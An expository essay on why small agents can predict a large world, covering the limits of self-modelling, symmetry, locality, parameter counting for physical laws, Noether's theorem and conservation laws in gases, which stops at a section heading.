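# Why a world with symmetries, conservation laws and natural abstractions can be predicted by small agents

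## How a small part of the world can predict the rest

Small physical systems often predict large ones. Astronomers predict eclipses decades ahead, and weather services forecast tomorrow's wind. *Why Our Universe Is Comprehensible* (Hartle 2016) gives the example of a frog that catches a fly by using a crude and probably hard-wired version of Newton's laws of motion. Each of these predictors is part of the world and subject to the same laws as the thing it predicts, and none contains anything close to a full description of that thing. A small agent is a part of the world that predicts other parts with far less memory, data and computing power than a full simulation would need. Epistemology and the philosophy of physics include the question of which features of the world let small agents succeed.

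In *Physics & reality*, Einstein (1936) gave the puzzle its best-known wording: "the eternal mystery of the world is its comprehensibility." By "comprehensibility" he meant only that thinking can bring some sort of order into sense impressions by using general concepts and relations between them. He called even this a miracle, and he expected that nobody would ever understand it. His definition leaves out how much order there is, which we can measure by counting.

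### Why no small agent carries a full copy of the world

A system's microstate is its complete lowest-level description at one moment. If all that matters about three coins on a table is which way up they lie, "heads, tails, heads" is a microstate. Suppose a finite world consists of an agent with m possible states and everything else, with r possible states. To hold a full copy of everything else, the agent needs a different internal state for each of the r possibilities, so m must be at least r. Measured in bits, the agent would have to make up at least half the world. A copy that also included the agent would need m × r internal states, but the agent has only m, so this is possible only if nothing exists outside the agent.

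A clever encoding does not solve this problem. A code that distinguishes every microstate needs as many codewords as there are microstates, so it can make only a small fraction of the descriptions much shorter. Fewer than one in 500,000 bit strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A small agent can therefore predict well only if the actual microstate is one of the rare ones with a short description, or if the agent doesn't need most of the information in it.

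In *Embedded Agency*, the AI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she acts on, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Standard Bayesian reasoning, the usual theory of learning, starts with a large collection of complete hypotheses about the world and rules out those that observations contradict. Emmy has no room for even one such hypothesis, so she must use models that leave things out.

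In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about the same situation. Their environment can run any program and changes by one local rule applied everywhere, and the agent is a finite patch of it. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which all the cells of a grid update at once by the same rule, each based only on its own state and its neighbours' states. They prove that the size of the agent's internal state space limits its capacity. A bigger agent has a higher limit, but there are always patterns of input and output it cannot produce.

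Some impossibility results are more dramatic, but it is easy to read too much into them. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, later nicknamed Laplace's demon, that knows the position and velocity of every particle and computes the whole future from them. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that no physical device inside the universe can do this without error, whatever the laws of physics. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a short version of the argument. Ask the demon this morning: "At noon, will the universe be in some state other than one in which you are answering yes?" If the demon is answering yes at noon, the true answer is no, and if it is answering no, the true answer is yes. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does a second demon built to correct the first, because the argument applies to the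 pair as a single device. *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) adds that no observer can tell apart all the present states of a system that contains the observer, in classical or quantum physics.

Because these theorems hold in every possible universe, they explain little about this one. The demon fails on a question about its own answer, but the proof doesn't rule out predicting an eclipse. In daily life, small agents are limited by their size, as a bottle of air shows.

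### A litre of air

A litre of air at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. If we treat each molecule as a point, it has three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates. Storing each coordinate at 32 bits gives between nine and ten decimal digits of precision, and one snapshot of the litre takes 6 × 32 × 2.5 × 10^22 bits, or about 5 × 10^24.

Estimates of how much a human brain can store are rough. *Artificial Stupidity*, an article on the limits of human cognition, reports a customary range of 10^10 to 10^15 bits that goes back to Alan Turing. Its own estimate is 10^14 bits, assuming one bit for each of about 10^14 synapses. Such counts may be too high. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that counting the possible states of a synapse measures what an ideal observer could read directly, not necessarily what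 a network of neurons can store and reliably retrieve. Even at 10^15 bits per brain, the top of the range, storing the snapshot would take five billion brains.

And yet predicting the pressure on the walls of the bottle takes one line:

p = NkT / V

N is the number of molecules, T is the absolute temperature, V is the volume, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 293 kelvin the formula gives about 101,000 pascals, which is ordinary atmospheric pressure. Storing N, T and V at 32 bits each takes 96 bits.

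Those three numbers form a macrostate, a short summary of a microstate. A coarse-graining maps many microstates to one macrostate, for example by replacing all the individual velocities with one temperature. In Hartle's example, astronomers can follow the Moon's orbit by tracking its centre of mass at a series of moments, ignoring the positions of its individual particles.

A summary can be short and still be useless for prediction. A single bit can record whether the number of molecules in the left half of the bottle is odd or even. This coarse-graining is shorter than the temperature, but it is useless a nanosecond later, because by then an enormous number of molecules have crossed the middle. In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, a speculative preprint on the physical limits of intelligence, Li (2026) states that the macrostates must also have stable dynamics of their own,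 so that the next one follows from the present one without going back to the molecules.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. A fair die has six equally likely outcomes, which is an uncertainty of 2.58 bits. Learning whether the result is odd or even leaves three outcomes, or 1.58 bits, so the mutual information between the result and whether it is even is exactly one bit. The odd-or-even bit of the gas shares almost no information with anything an instrument could read a moment later, while the temperature shares a lot with the reading of a pressure gauge. Someone who already knows N, T and V would learn almost nothing more about that reading from the positions of the molecules.

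### The three costs of prediction

A predictor has three separate requirements: data to learn the rule, memory to track the state, and computation to work out the consequences. Predicting the pressure of a gas takes little of any of these, because somebody has already found the rule, a few numbers describe the state, and the arithmetic is trivial. In *Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of Quantum Cosmology*, a paper for a 1995 workshop on the limits of science, Hartle makes a related distinction between three sources of limits: what the laws leave unspecified, the difficulty of computing what they imply, and the process of induction and test by which people arrive at laws.

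The rule is usually a dynamical law, such as the equation of a swinging pendulum, which takes the state of the world at one time to its state at a later time. In *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity*, Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017) consider how much data it would take to find such a law by observation alone, with no theory. The most natural method is to search the past for a state close to the present one and predict that what followed then will follow now. This works only if the system has come near its present state before. The waiting time for such a return grows roughly as (L/ε)^D, where L is the range over which the system varies, ε is the precision wanted, and D is the number of dimensions in which the system really moves. With a precision of one part in a hundred, a system with two dimensions requires about 10^4 observations, one with six requires 10^12,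 and one with eight requires 10^16. At one observation a second, 10^12 observations would take over 30,000 years. Chibbaro and Vulpiani conclude that the method is useless beyond about six dimensions, even in the most favourable case, where the observer knows in advance that the system is deterministic and which variables describe it.

Physicists derived the equations of fluid flow from Newton's mechanics, some thermodynamics and the assumption that matter is continuous, rather than finding them by that method. Newton's mechanics was itself feasible to learn partly because the same law holds in every place and at every time (a symmetry), so observations made in one laboratory are evidence about the law everywhere.

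A simple law can govern a system whose state takes a huge number of quantities to describe. The equations for an incompressible fluid fit on one line, but the number of quantities needed to describe a turbulent flow grows as the 9/4 power of its Reynolds number, a measure of how strongly the flow tends towards turbulence. For Reynolds numbers between 10^6 and 10^9, which Chibbaro and Vulpiani give as typical of fully developed turbulence, that is between about 3 × 10^13 and 2 × 10^20 quantities, more than anyone can measure. The equations still predict the velocity field well over short times, and averages and statistical patterns over long ones.

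Computation can be the obstacle even when the other two requirements are negligible. The rules of chess take a page and a position fits in a few dozen bytes, yet nobody has worked out the result of perfect play from the opening position. Some physical processes may be impossible to predict without running every step, a property known as computational irreducibility. Following every molecule in the litre of air is also beyond any computer we have. The molecules undergo roughly 10^32 collisions each second, and a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations a second would need about three million years to follow one second of them, even at an absurdly optimistic one operation per collision. Hartle sensibly objects to such examples because nobody can measure the molecules' starting positions or their predicted paths, so we lose little by being unable to compute them. Computational limits matter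 more for things that are easy to measure but hard to compute.

The reverse is also possible. A machine could have 40 bits (five bytes) of state and a table, filled in by coin tosses, that gives the successor of each state. Each step is a single look-up, but no entry in the table gives information about any other, so an observer who wants to predict the machine from any state has to see about 10^12 transitions first.

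### A short law and a short record

A popular answer to Einstein is that the world is comprehensible because it is compressible. The standard measure of compressibility is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million repetitions of "10" have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can write "10" a million times. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Chibbaro and Vulpiani borrow the example of sending data to a friend on Mars, who needs only a few formulas to reconstruct tables of logarithms but needs every draw to know the lottery results. The choice of programming language changes the value by at most a fixed amount. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a low value doesn't show how much computation is needed to produce the object.

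The claim that the world is compressible could be about its law or about the record of everything that happens. These claims differ because the record also depends on the initial condition, the starting state that the dynamical law does not fix. In Hartle's example, Newton's theory compresses a long table of the planets' positions over a hundred years into two much shorter strings, one stating the theory and the other giving the initial condition, which is the planets' positions and velocities at a single time. The initial condition is short for a few planets, but for every particle in the universe, as Laplace's scheme required, it would be vastly longer than any treatise on mechanics.

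Chibbaro and Vulpiani use a system called the Bernoulli shift to show that a short law can produce output with no short description. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. In binary notation, each step moves the point one place to the right and deletes the digit that has crossed it, so 0.1101… becomes 0.101…, then 0.01…. The law is very short, but every step uses up one digit of the starting number, so a forecast 100 steps ahead needs more than 100 correct binary digits at the start. For almost all starting numbers, the sequence of digits has no shorter description. The physicist Paul Davies had written that chaotic systems are not algorithmically compressible. Chibbaro and Vulpiani reply that this confuses the law, which is trivially compressible, with the output, which usually isn't because the initial condition isn't.

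In a deterministic world, the law and the starting microstate fix everything that follows, so the full record can be compressed to little more than those two. A small agent can't use this compression, because it can't store the starting microstate of even a bottle of air. In quantum mechanics, Hartle argues, the initial state of the universe can be simple although the present is complicated, because the theory gives only probabilities for what develops from that state. When Murray Gell-Mann asked him why he wasn't rich if he knew the wave function of the universe, Hartle replied that it predicts very little with certainty, and not much about the stock market.

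In *Sources of Predictability*, Hartle holds that science can predict only the regularities in what people observe, never the whole of it. It is logically possible that a short program with no input generates every leaf and every human action, but Hartle sees no evidence that the universe is so regular. Many of the useful regularities are conditional. For example, present theories of the initial condition do not predict the orbit of Mars with any significant probability unless they are combined with a few earlier sightings of the planet, which make the prediction nearly certain.

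## Why symmetry and locality leave few rules to learn

A few sightings of Mars are enough to predict its orbit because the law of gravitation that applies to Mars also applies to the Moon and to a stone dropped in Pisa. Most known laws of physics leave little to learn because they are the same everywhere, which is a symmetry, and because under them each thing directly affects only what is near it, which is locality.

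### Symmetric laws and lopsided states

A symmetry of a law is a transformation that leaves the law unchanged, meaning that if you apply it to the whole of any history the law allows, the law also allows the result. Shifts are symmetries of the Game of Life. If you move a pattern of live cells ten squares to the right and run the game, you get the same outcome as before, ten squares further right. In symbols, if U is one step of the law and T is the transformation, T is a symmetry when U(T(s)) = T(U(s)) for every state s.

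A state has the symmetry only if T(s) = s, which is much rarer. An empty Game of Life board looks the same after any shift, but a board with a cluster of live cells in one corner doesn't, even though the same rule applies at every square. Wigner (1964), in *Symmetry and conservation laws*, points out that Newton did not formulate his equations in any special coordinate system, so all points and directions in space are equivalent in them. They are not equivalent in the solar system, which has one heavy body in the middle and planets that all circle it in the same direction. Chibbaro and Vulpiani recount that Newton noticed this regularity and attributed it to the initial condition. They add that Wigner considered the distinction between laws and initial conditions Newton's most important contribution to science, ahead of the laws of motion and gravitation.

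If a deterministic law U respects a symmetry T, a symmetric state stays symmetric, because if T(s) = s then T(U(s)) = U(T(s)) = U(s). Under such a law, any asymmetry in the world today must have been there from the start. In quantum mechanics, a symmetric starting state makes the probabilities symmetric, but the actual outcome can be asymmetric. In Hartle's account, the early universe was nearly smooth, and galaxies grew from quantum fluctuations by gravitational attraction.

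In an extract reprinted in *Classic texts* (Brading and Castellani 2009), Wigner calls the separation of laws from initial conditions an "artifice". People assign the complicated part of the world to initial conditions, which they treat as accidental, and simple laws can describe what remains. Initial conditions still matter to a small agent, but it can look up the few it needs, such as where Mars was last month.

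### Events, laws and invariance principles

In his Nobel lecture, *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles* (1963), Wigner distinguished three levels of knowledge about the physical world, which the bending of light in water can illustrate. One event is a beam hitting the water in a certain tank at 30 degrees from the vertical and continuing at 22 degrees. Snell's law connects many such events: the sine of the first angle divided by the sine of the second is always about 1.33 for water. An invariance principle is a statement about laws, for example that Snell's law will hold tomorrow, in another town, and with the tank turned to face north.

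Snell's law doesn't fix the angle of incidence, which the experimenter chooses. *Learning Symmetry from Eugene P. Wigner* quotes a passage in which Wigner compares laws of nature to legal ones, which regulate behaviour under certain conditions and otherwise leave a lot of freedom. TodayInSci, a collection of quotations, quotes him as saying that anyone who knew every event, everywhere and at all times, would have no use for the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, anyone who knew every law would have no use for invariance principles. Both are useful to agents who have seen a few events and want to know about others.

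Wigner's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960) argues that science depends on invariance. Galileo found that two rocks dropped together from the same height land together. This is also true in other places and at other times, and Wigner writes that without invariance of this kind "physics would not be possible". He doesn't spell out why, but the reason is that nobody can repeat an experiment at the same place and time. If the law were different at every place and moment, each trial would test a different law, and no number of trials would support a prediction about the next one.

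This argument proves slightly less than Wigner's wording suggests. Physics would still be possible if a law varied slowly or in a pattern that people could learn, though a law that changed without any pattern would leave nothing to learn. A falling stone, for example, accelerates at 9.78 metres per second squared at the equator and 9.83 at the poles, so the rule "stones accelerate at 9.8" is not exactly true everywhere. Newton's theory attributes the difference to the Earth's shape and rotation, which are part of the state of the world, and the law stays the same everywhere.

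Wigner was also surprised by how many conditions make no difference to Galileo's result, such as whether it is raining, whether the experiment takes place indoors, or who drops the rocks. He calls this an invariance too, but of a different kind, because experimenters can't use a general principle to work out in advance which conditions will be irrelevant. Galileo, for example, had to find out that he should use fairly heavy bodies.

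Another symmetry is that swapping two electrons leaves the laws of physics unchanged. All electrons have the same mass and charge, so a physicist can measure one and use the results for all of them. The litre of air from the previous section contains about 3.6 × 10^23 electrons. If each had its own mass and charge, the physicist would have to measure every one before predicting what they do.

### What locality saves

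Symmetry lets an agent reuse what it learns, and locality limits how much of the world it has to look at. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours, so its state after t steps depends only on the (2t + 1) × (2t + 1) square around it. To predict a cell ten steps ahead, an observer needs to know 441 cells, even if the board has a trillion.

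In physics, nothing can influence a distant place before a light signal could get there. An experiment on the Moon cannot affect one on Earth for about 1.3 seconds. Roberts (2021) argues in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* that quantum entanglement, which Einstein worried was an influence across space, is not an exception. Measurements on two widely separated entangled particles give correlated results, but Roberts says the entanglement arises from entirely local interactions and gives nobody a way to change the outcome of a faraway experiment.

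Within a second, an influence travelling at the speed of light can reach the litre of air from anywhere within 300,000 kilometres, but most influences from far away are too weak to matter, or something blocks them. As a result, we can study subsystems such as stars, atoms and animals almost as if nothing else existed. Hartle sees no reason to expect such nearly isolated subsystems in a universe with an arbitrary dynamical law and an arbitrary initial state. He thinks that locality is necessary for them but not enough, because the nearly smooth early universe had no separate subsystems. People also build isolated systems on purpose. Wigner considers machines such as radars and nuclear reactors the physicist's most spectacular accomplishment, because their builders create a situation in which they know all the conditions that matter.

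Chibbaro and Vulpiani list Newton's equations among the laws that obey locality. Newton's law of gravitation fits poorly there, since it has every mass pulling on every other immediately, at any distance. General relativity, which replaced it, is local, and changes in gravity travel at the speed of light. But even under Newton's law, the pull weakens with the square of the distance. The nearest star system pulls on Mars less than a ten-billionth as strongly as the Sun does, so astronomers can ignore it when they predict Mars's orbit.

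### Roberts's parameter count

Roberts, a theoretical physicist, measures how much these restrictions simplify a law by counting the parameters that someone would have to measure to learn it. In a system of N components that can each point up or down, the law assigns an energy to every arrangement. This energy is a sum of terms, one for each group of components that interact. Each term has its own strength, and these strengths are the law's parameters.

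Without any restriction, every possible group of components can interact. Each component is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2^N groups. For 20 components that makes 1,048,576, including the single components and the empty group. The number of possible arrangements is also 1,048,576, so learning the law takes as many measurements as recording the energy of every arrangement. Roberts concludes that such a theory has no predictive power, because it is just a look-up table of experiments already done.

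Suppose next that each interaction involves at most k components. The number of parameters is then roughly N^k divided by a constant. If only pairs interact, 20 components have 190 possible interactions. Roberts calls this limit on interactions sparsity and considers it far too weak to describe our universe, because any component could still interact with any other, however far apart.

Locality in space removes most of the remaining interactions. If the 20 components form a ring and each interacts only with its two neighbours, there are 20 links, and so 20 parameters. (On a grid with d dimensions, N components have about N × d links.) Translation invariance, the symmetry under shifts in position, makes every link equally strong, so the law has one parameter regardless of the ring's length.

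| Restriction on the law | Parameters | N = 20 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2^N | 1,048,576 | about 2 × 10^90 |
| Only pairs interact | N(N − 1)/2 | 190 | 44,850 |
| Only neighbours on a ring interact | N | 20 | 300 |
| All links have the same strength | constant | 1 | 1 |

An unrestricted law for just 300 components would have more parameters than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

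A single measurement is enough to learn the last law in the table. Under this law, each link contributes −J to the energy if its two components point the same way and +J if they don't. If all 20 components point up and an experimenter flips one, two links change from −J to +J, so the energy rises by 4J. By measuring this rise, the experimenter learns J and can calculate the energies of all 1,048,576 arrangements.

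Roberts's real example is quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrically charged matter. One number, about 1/137, sets the strength of the interaction between electrons and light. After measuring it on Earth, physicists can predict more or less any experiment with light and matter, on the Moon as well as here. (Strictly, they often also need the mass of the electron.)

The count is right only if the experimenter already knows which restrictions apply. Finding this out takes more information, but the amount can be small. Suppose you know that 20 components form a ring but not in what order. There are about 6 × 10^16 possible orders, so you are missing 56 bits, which you could get by testing all 190 pairs. Learning that only pairs interact is much harder, because strictly you can rule out interactions among larger groups only by testing those groups. Physicists assume that only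 pairs interact and see whether their predictions work. The count also covers only the law. Describing the current state of the ring takes another 20 bits, and that number does grow with the size of the system.

### Low-order energy functions

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, use a similar count to explain the success of neural networks, which are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numbers. There are 256^1,000,000 possible black-and-white photographs with a million pixels and 256 shades per pixel, and an arbitrary rule for sorting them into cats and dogs would need a separate entry for each. Yet networks with only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers distinguish cats from dogs well. Lin and colleagues infer that the rules people care about are a tiny and unusual fraction of all possible rules, and they look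 to physics for the reason.

A system's Hamiltonian is a function that gives its energy in each state and determines its laws of motion. Lin and colleagues observe that the Hamiltonians in physics are usually polynomials of degree two to four, so each term multiplies at most four variables. The Standard Model, the current theory of the known particles and of all forces except gravity, has a Hamiltonian of degree four. Locality and symmetry help limit the model to 32 parameters.

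One of their explanations is that a smooth function looks like a low-order polynomial near any given point. The energy of a pendulum at angle θ is proportional to 1 − cos θ, which is nearly θ²/2 for small swings. The error is about a quarter of one per cent at 10 degrees, but 23 per cent at 90 degrees. They also appeal to renormalisation, a method for working out what a law looks like on larger scales, where higher-order terms tend to become negligible. A third explanation is that the sum of many small independent influences tends to follow a bell curve, whose negative logarithm is a polynomial of degree two. Lin and colleagues treat the negative logarithm of a probability as a kind of energy, which lets them apply the same reasoning to data of any sort.

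Even a polynomial of low degree can have many coefficients. A general polynomial of degree two in a million pixels has about 5 × 10^11, so Lin and colleagues, like Roberts, also assume locality and symmetry. In their example, a microphone records the air pressure at n successive moments. A general polynomial of degree two in these readings has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 parameters, or 231 for 20 readings. Allowing only neighbouring moments to interact reduces this to 2n, or 40, and requiring the same rule at every moment leaves 3. They also prove that a network can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy with only four artificial neurons, so a polynomial with few terms needs only a small network.

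If a simple Hamiltonian generates some data, but an observer sees only some of the variables or arbitrary functions of them, the pattern in what the observer sees will usually be complicated. This is a serious limitation, because small agents are nearly always in that position. A camera, for example, records light from a cat's fur but not the individual particles that make up the cat.

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, accept that facts about the world help to explain why networks succeed, but they doubt that the functions networks learn are simple. Correlations between two pixels at a time are enough to judge whether both pixels belong to the same object. They argue that telling a dog from a cat requires correlations among many pixels at once, and that the functions that capture these are probably complicated. Even if networks did learn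 simple functions in physics, their relevance to recognising dogs would still need explaining. They find better evidence in the images themselves. Sets as different as handwritten digits, clothes and animals share a statistical pattern that looks the same at every scale and that uncorrelated random data lacks.

Lin and colleagues can reply that complicated correlations may have simple causes. In the ring of 20 components, only neighbouring pairs interact, but the ring still has correlations among four components that a bell curve can't have. They also argue that an image results from a sequence of steps (an animal adopts a posture, light bounces off it, a lens forms a picture), and that each step may be simple even though the combination isn't. They call it plausible that a network with many layers can undo such steps efficiently, but they don't show this for photographs of cats. Their argument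 is convincing for the laws of physics but only suggestive for everyday patterns.

### Whether the simplicity lies in the description

How sparse a law is depends on the variables used to write it. If we relabel the one-parameter ring's arrangements at random, so that each pattern of ups and downs stands for a different one, the physics stays the same but the energy function needs close to a million terms. Roberts acknowledges that sparse theories have a "preferred basis", a set of variables in which they are simple. A sceptic might conclude that the simplicity comes from our notation.

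But relabelling can't make every law sparse. It changes which arrangement has which energy, but not the list of energies. The one-parameter ring has only 11 different energies, while a law with a million independently chosen strengths will almost certainly have about a million, so no relabelling can turn one into the other. So if a law is simple in some set of variables, that is a fact about the world, even though the law looks complicated in most others.

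An agent still has to find those variables. Chibbaro and Vulpiani think this is the main effort in building a theory of anything nontrivial, and that there is usually no definitive method for it. Even predicting a pendulum's motion requires its velocity as well as its angle, because a photograph of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing doesn't show whether it is moving left or right.

Locality helps agents because eyes, hands and thermometers all respond to what is happening in one place. Roberts argues that people are themselves local parts of the universe, so the experiments they can imagine and carry out are local, and it is no wonder that their theories predict the results. Roberts accepts that we can't perform many nonlocal experiments, and that their results would look like noise to us. But this restriction can't be the only reason the world seems local, because it doesn't guarantee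 that local experiments will work. Their results could have depended on everything else in the universe, and then no two of them would have agreed.

### Approximate symmetries

Some of the symmetries physicists rely on are not exact. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, Wigner showed that most of the essential properties of atomic nuclei follow from symmetries of the laws of motion. One of these is that the force between two particles in the nucleus is the same whether they are protons or neutrons. This symmetry is approximate, because the neutron is about 0.14 per cent heavier than the proton and only protons repel each other electrically. Wigner had used the symmetry between left and right in his earlier work on electrons, but in 1957 physicists found that the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, violates it.

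An approximate symmetry is nearly as useful to a small agent as an exact one if departures from it are small or follow a pattern. If the links of the ring differ in strength by up to one per cent, an observer who measures one link and assumes that the rest are equal will be wrong by about one per cent at most. If the strength rises and falls smoothly once around the ring, describing it takes more than one number but far fewer than 20. Three are enough: the average, the size of the variation and the position of the peak. Hartle counts both exact and approximate symmetries as sources of predictability because they give rise to conserved quantities (the subject of Noether's theorem), which make the motion of some systems tractable to compute.

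Agents have to learn more where a symmetry fails badly. The physical laws that matter for anatomy are very nearly left-right symmetric, but human bodies aren't. Medical students have to learn where the heart is because they can't assume that the left side of the chest mirrors the right.

### Locality and compressibility

Chibbaro and Vulpiani argue that people can understand the world because of "a series of lucky facts", in particular that physical laws are local in space and time and that phenomena on different scales can often be described separately. They call it a truism that the world is comprehensible because it is compressible, since they think this amounts to saying that laws of nature exist.

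Locality can itself be seen as a kind of compression, and Roberts presents it that way when he counts how much shorter it makes the description of a law. A world of pure coin tosses would have no such description, so "truism" is too strong a word for the claim that ours is compressible. But Chibbaro and Vulpiani are right that a short law is not enough. Suppose the next state of every cell were the output of a scrambling function, like those used in cryptography, applied to all the cells at once. This law could be written as a program of about a page, but a small agent who knew it perfectly still couldn't predict a single cell, because it would first have to read the state of the entire world.

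## Why conservation laws leave few quantities to track

An agent that knows a short law still needs to know something about the state of the world, and describing the state of a litre of air at one instant takes about 5 × 10^24 bits. Conservation laws are a large part of why agents can make predictions with much less information. A conserved quantity is a function of the state whose value stays constant in an isolated system. The best-known example is energy, and someone who measures the total energy of an isolated system today also knows what it will be next year.

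### Noether's theorem

Many conserved quantities come from symmetries. In *Invariant Variation Problems* (1918), Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of a law gives a conserved quantity if the law comes from an action.

To see what an action is, take a ball of mass m moving along a line, with position q and velocity v. Its Lagrangian L is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, ½mv² − V(q). Adding up L over the whole duration of a path gives the action of that path. Of all the paths between two given endpoints, the ball takes one whose action stays the same, to first order, under any slight change to the path. This is equivalent to the Euler–Lagrange equation:

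d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q

For the ball, it reduces to Newton's law that mass times acceleration equals force.

Momentum is the easier case. If L doesn't depend on position, the right-hand side is zero, so ∂L/∂v, which is mv for the ball, never changes. Now take two balls that push on each other with a force that depends only on the distance between them. Shifting both by the same amount doesn't change L, so their two right-hand sides add up to zero, and the total momentum stays constant even though each ball's momentum can change.

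For energy, start with how L changes as the ball moves. It changes because the position changes, because the velocity changes, and possibly because the formula for L itself depends on the time:

dL/dt = (∂L/∂q) v + (∂L/∂v) dv/dt + ∂L/∂t

By the Euler–Lagrange equation, we can replace ∂L/∂q with d/dt (∂L/∂v). The first two terms then combine, by the product rule, into d/dt (v ∂L/∂v), and rearranging gives

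d/dt (v ∂L/∂v − L) = −∂L/∂t

If L doesn't depend explicitly on time, the right-hand side is zero, so the quantity in brackets is constant. For the ball, that quantity is mv² − (½mv² − V), which equals ½mv² + V, the energy.

L depends explicitly on time only if its formula changes with time. As a pendulum swings, the value of L changes but the formula stays the same. If gravity were ten per cent stronger on Wednesdays, the formula would change too. Someone could then use 98 joules to lift a kilogram by ten metres on Tuesday, drop it on Wednesday and get about 108 joules back.

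People often first meet Noether's theorem through a Lagrangian with a variable missing, according to *On the wonderfulness of Noether's theorems, 100 years later, and Routh reduction* (2018). The general version covers any continuous family of transformations and gives one conserved quantity for each number needed to specify a member of the family. Shifts in time take one number and give energy, shifts in space take three and give the components of momentum, and rotations take three and give the components of angular momentum. Noether also proved a converse, from conserved quantities to symmetries, so the theorem alone doesn't settle which of the two is more basic.

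Both conditions are necessary. A mirror reflection can't be built up from tiny reflections, so the theorem doesn't give a conserved quantity for it. An equation can also have a symmetry without coming from an action, and then the matching conserved quantity may not exist, as in the usual example of friction.

### A collision with an unknown force

A 1 kg ball rolling at 4 m/s hits a 3 kg ball at rest, head-on. The collision is elastic, meaning that none of the kinetic energy ends up as heat or vibration. We know nothing else about the force between the balls while they touch. If u and w are the velocities of the light and the heavy ball afterwards, conservation of momentum and energy require that

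u + 3w = 4

½u² + (3/2)w² = 8

Substituting u = 4 − 3w into the second equation gives 12w² = 24w, so w is 0 or 2. w = 0 describes the balls before they meet, so after the collision the light ball rolls back at 2 m/s and the heavy one rolls forward at 2 m/s.

To calculate the final velocities from the force, we would need to know how stiff the balls are and follow their deformation in tiny steps. The average force is 6,000 newtons if the contact lasts a millisecond and 60 newtons if it lasts a tenth of a second, but the final velocities are the same. A conserved quantity lets an agent calculate the outcome from the initial state without modeling what happens in between.

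In *Reality as simplicity*, Ruffini (2009) describes energy, mass and similar invariants as models that brains build to compress data from the senses. He points out that the constants of motion can describe a set of colliding billiard balls without mentioning time.

But conservation laws determine the velocities after a collision only if they supply as many equations as there are unknowns. If two balls move on a table instead of along a line, there are four unknown velocity components and only three equations (two for momentum, one for energy). The missing number depends on how far off-centre the balls meet and on the force between them. With three balls on a line, there are three unknowns and two equations. The litre of air has about 1.5 × 10^23 position and velocity coordinates, so seven conserved quantities leave almost as many unknowns as before. Conservation laws help with a gas in a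 different way.

### Why equilibrium needs so few numbers

Each molecule in the bottle collides several billion times a second, and these collisions change nearly everything about the gas. They can't change its total energy or the number of molecules. As Glorioso and Liu (2018), in *Lectures on non-equilibrium effective field theories and fluctuating hydrodynamics*, put it, the values of the conserved quantities specify the equilibrium state. This is why p = NkT/V works with three numbers. The collisions preserve N, T follows from the energy, and the glass fixes V. Momentum drops off the list because the walls push back on the gas. (The Telephone Theorem, which belongs to a later section, is a more general result about which information survives over long distances.)

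Most of the world isn't in equilibrium, though. A room can have a warm end and a cold end, and an agent may want to know how long the temperature difference will last. According to Glorioso and Liu, how long a disturbance lasts depends on whether the disturbed quantity is conserved. Suppose that the molecules in one spot move left and right faster than they move up and down. A few collisions there can remove this difference because it isn't conserved. Energy is conserved, so an excess of it remains until it travels to where there is too little.

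*Hydrodynamic noise in one dimension* (2025) explains the slowness by comparing the inside of a small cell of fluid with its boundary. Interactions inside the cell change everything except the conserved totals, which change only when something crosses the boundary. Many more interactions happen inside the cell than at its boundary. In a cube of air one centimetre across, only about one molecule in 24,000 is close enough to a face to leave through it before its next collision.

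We can also estimate how long the excess takes to spread. A molecule in air carries its energy about 70 nanometres before a collision sends it off in a new direction. After n random steps of length ℓ, it is typically only √n × ℓ from where it started, so covering a distance L takes about (L/ℓ)² steps. If each step takes a time τ, the total time is roughly L²/D, where the diffusivity D is about ℓ²/τ. For heat in still air, D is about 2 × 10^-5 square metres per second, so spreading over 10 cm takes roughly 500 seconds. A molecule's collisions are about 10^-10 seconds apart, so each molecule collides trillions of times while the temperature evens out.

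This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The exact time depends on the shape of the warm region and can be about ten times shorter, and in a real room draughts carry heat much faster than diffusion does. The time grows with the square of the distance, so heat takes about 14 hours to diffuse across a metre of perfectly still air. Differences in pressure travel as sound and cross 10 cm in about 0.3 milliseconds, which is still about three million times the interval between collisions. *Superdiffusion in spin chains* (2021) discusses magnetic materials in which conserved quantities spread in other ways. There too, the dynamics reduce to a few conserved densities once everything else has settled locally.

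A small agent can therefore divide the air into cells and track five numbers in each: mass, energy and the three components of momentum. At one cell per cubic millimetre and 32 bits per number, the litre takes 1.6 × 10^8 bits, or 20 megabytes. A gas in equilibrium takes only 96 bits, but the snapshot takes about 3 × 10^16 times as many bits as the cells do. Hartle likewise says that conservation laws are central to how statistical mechanics separates out the quantities that approach equilibrium slowly enough to have their own equations of motion.

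### Slow quantities and conserved quantities don't match exactly

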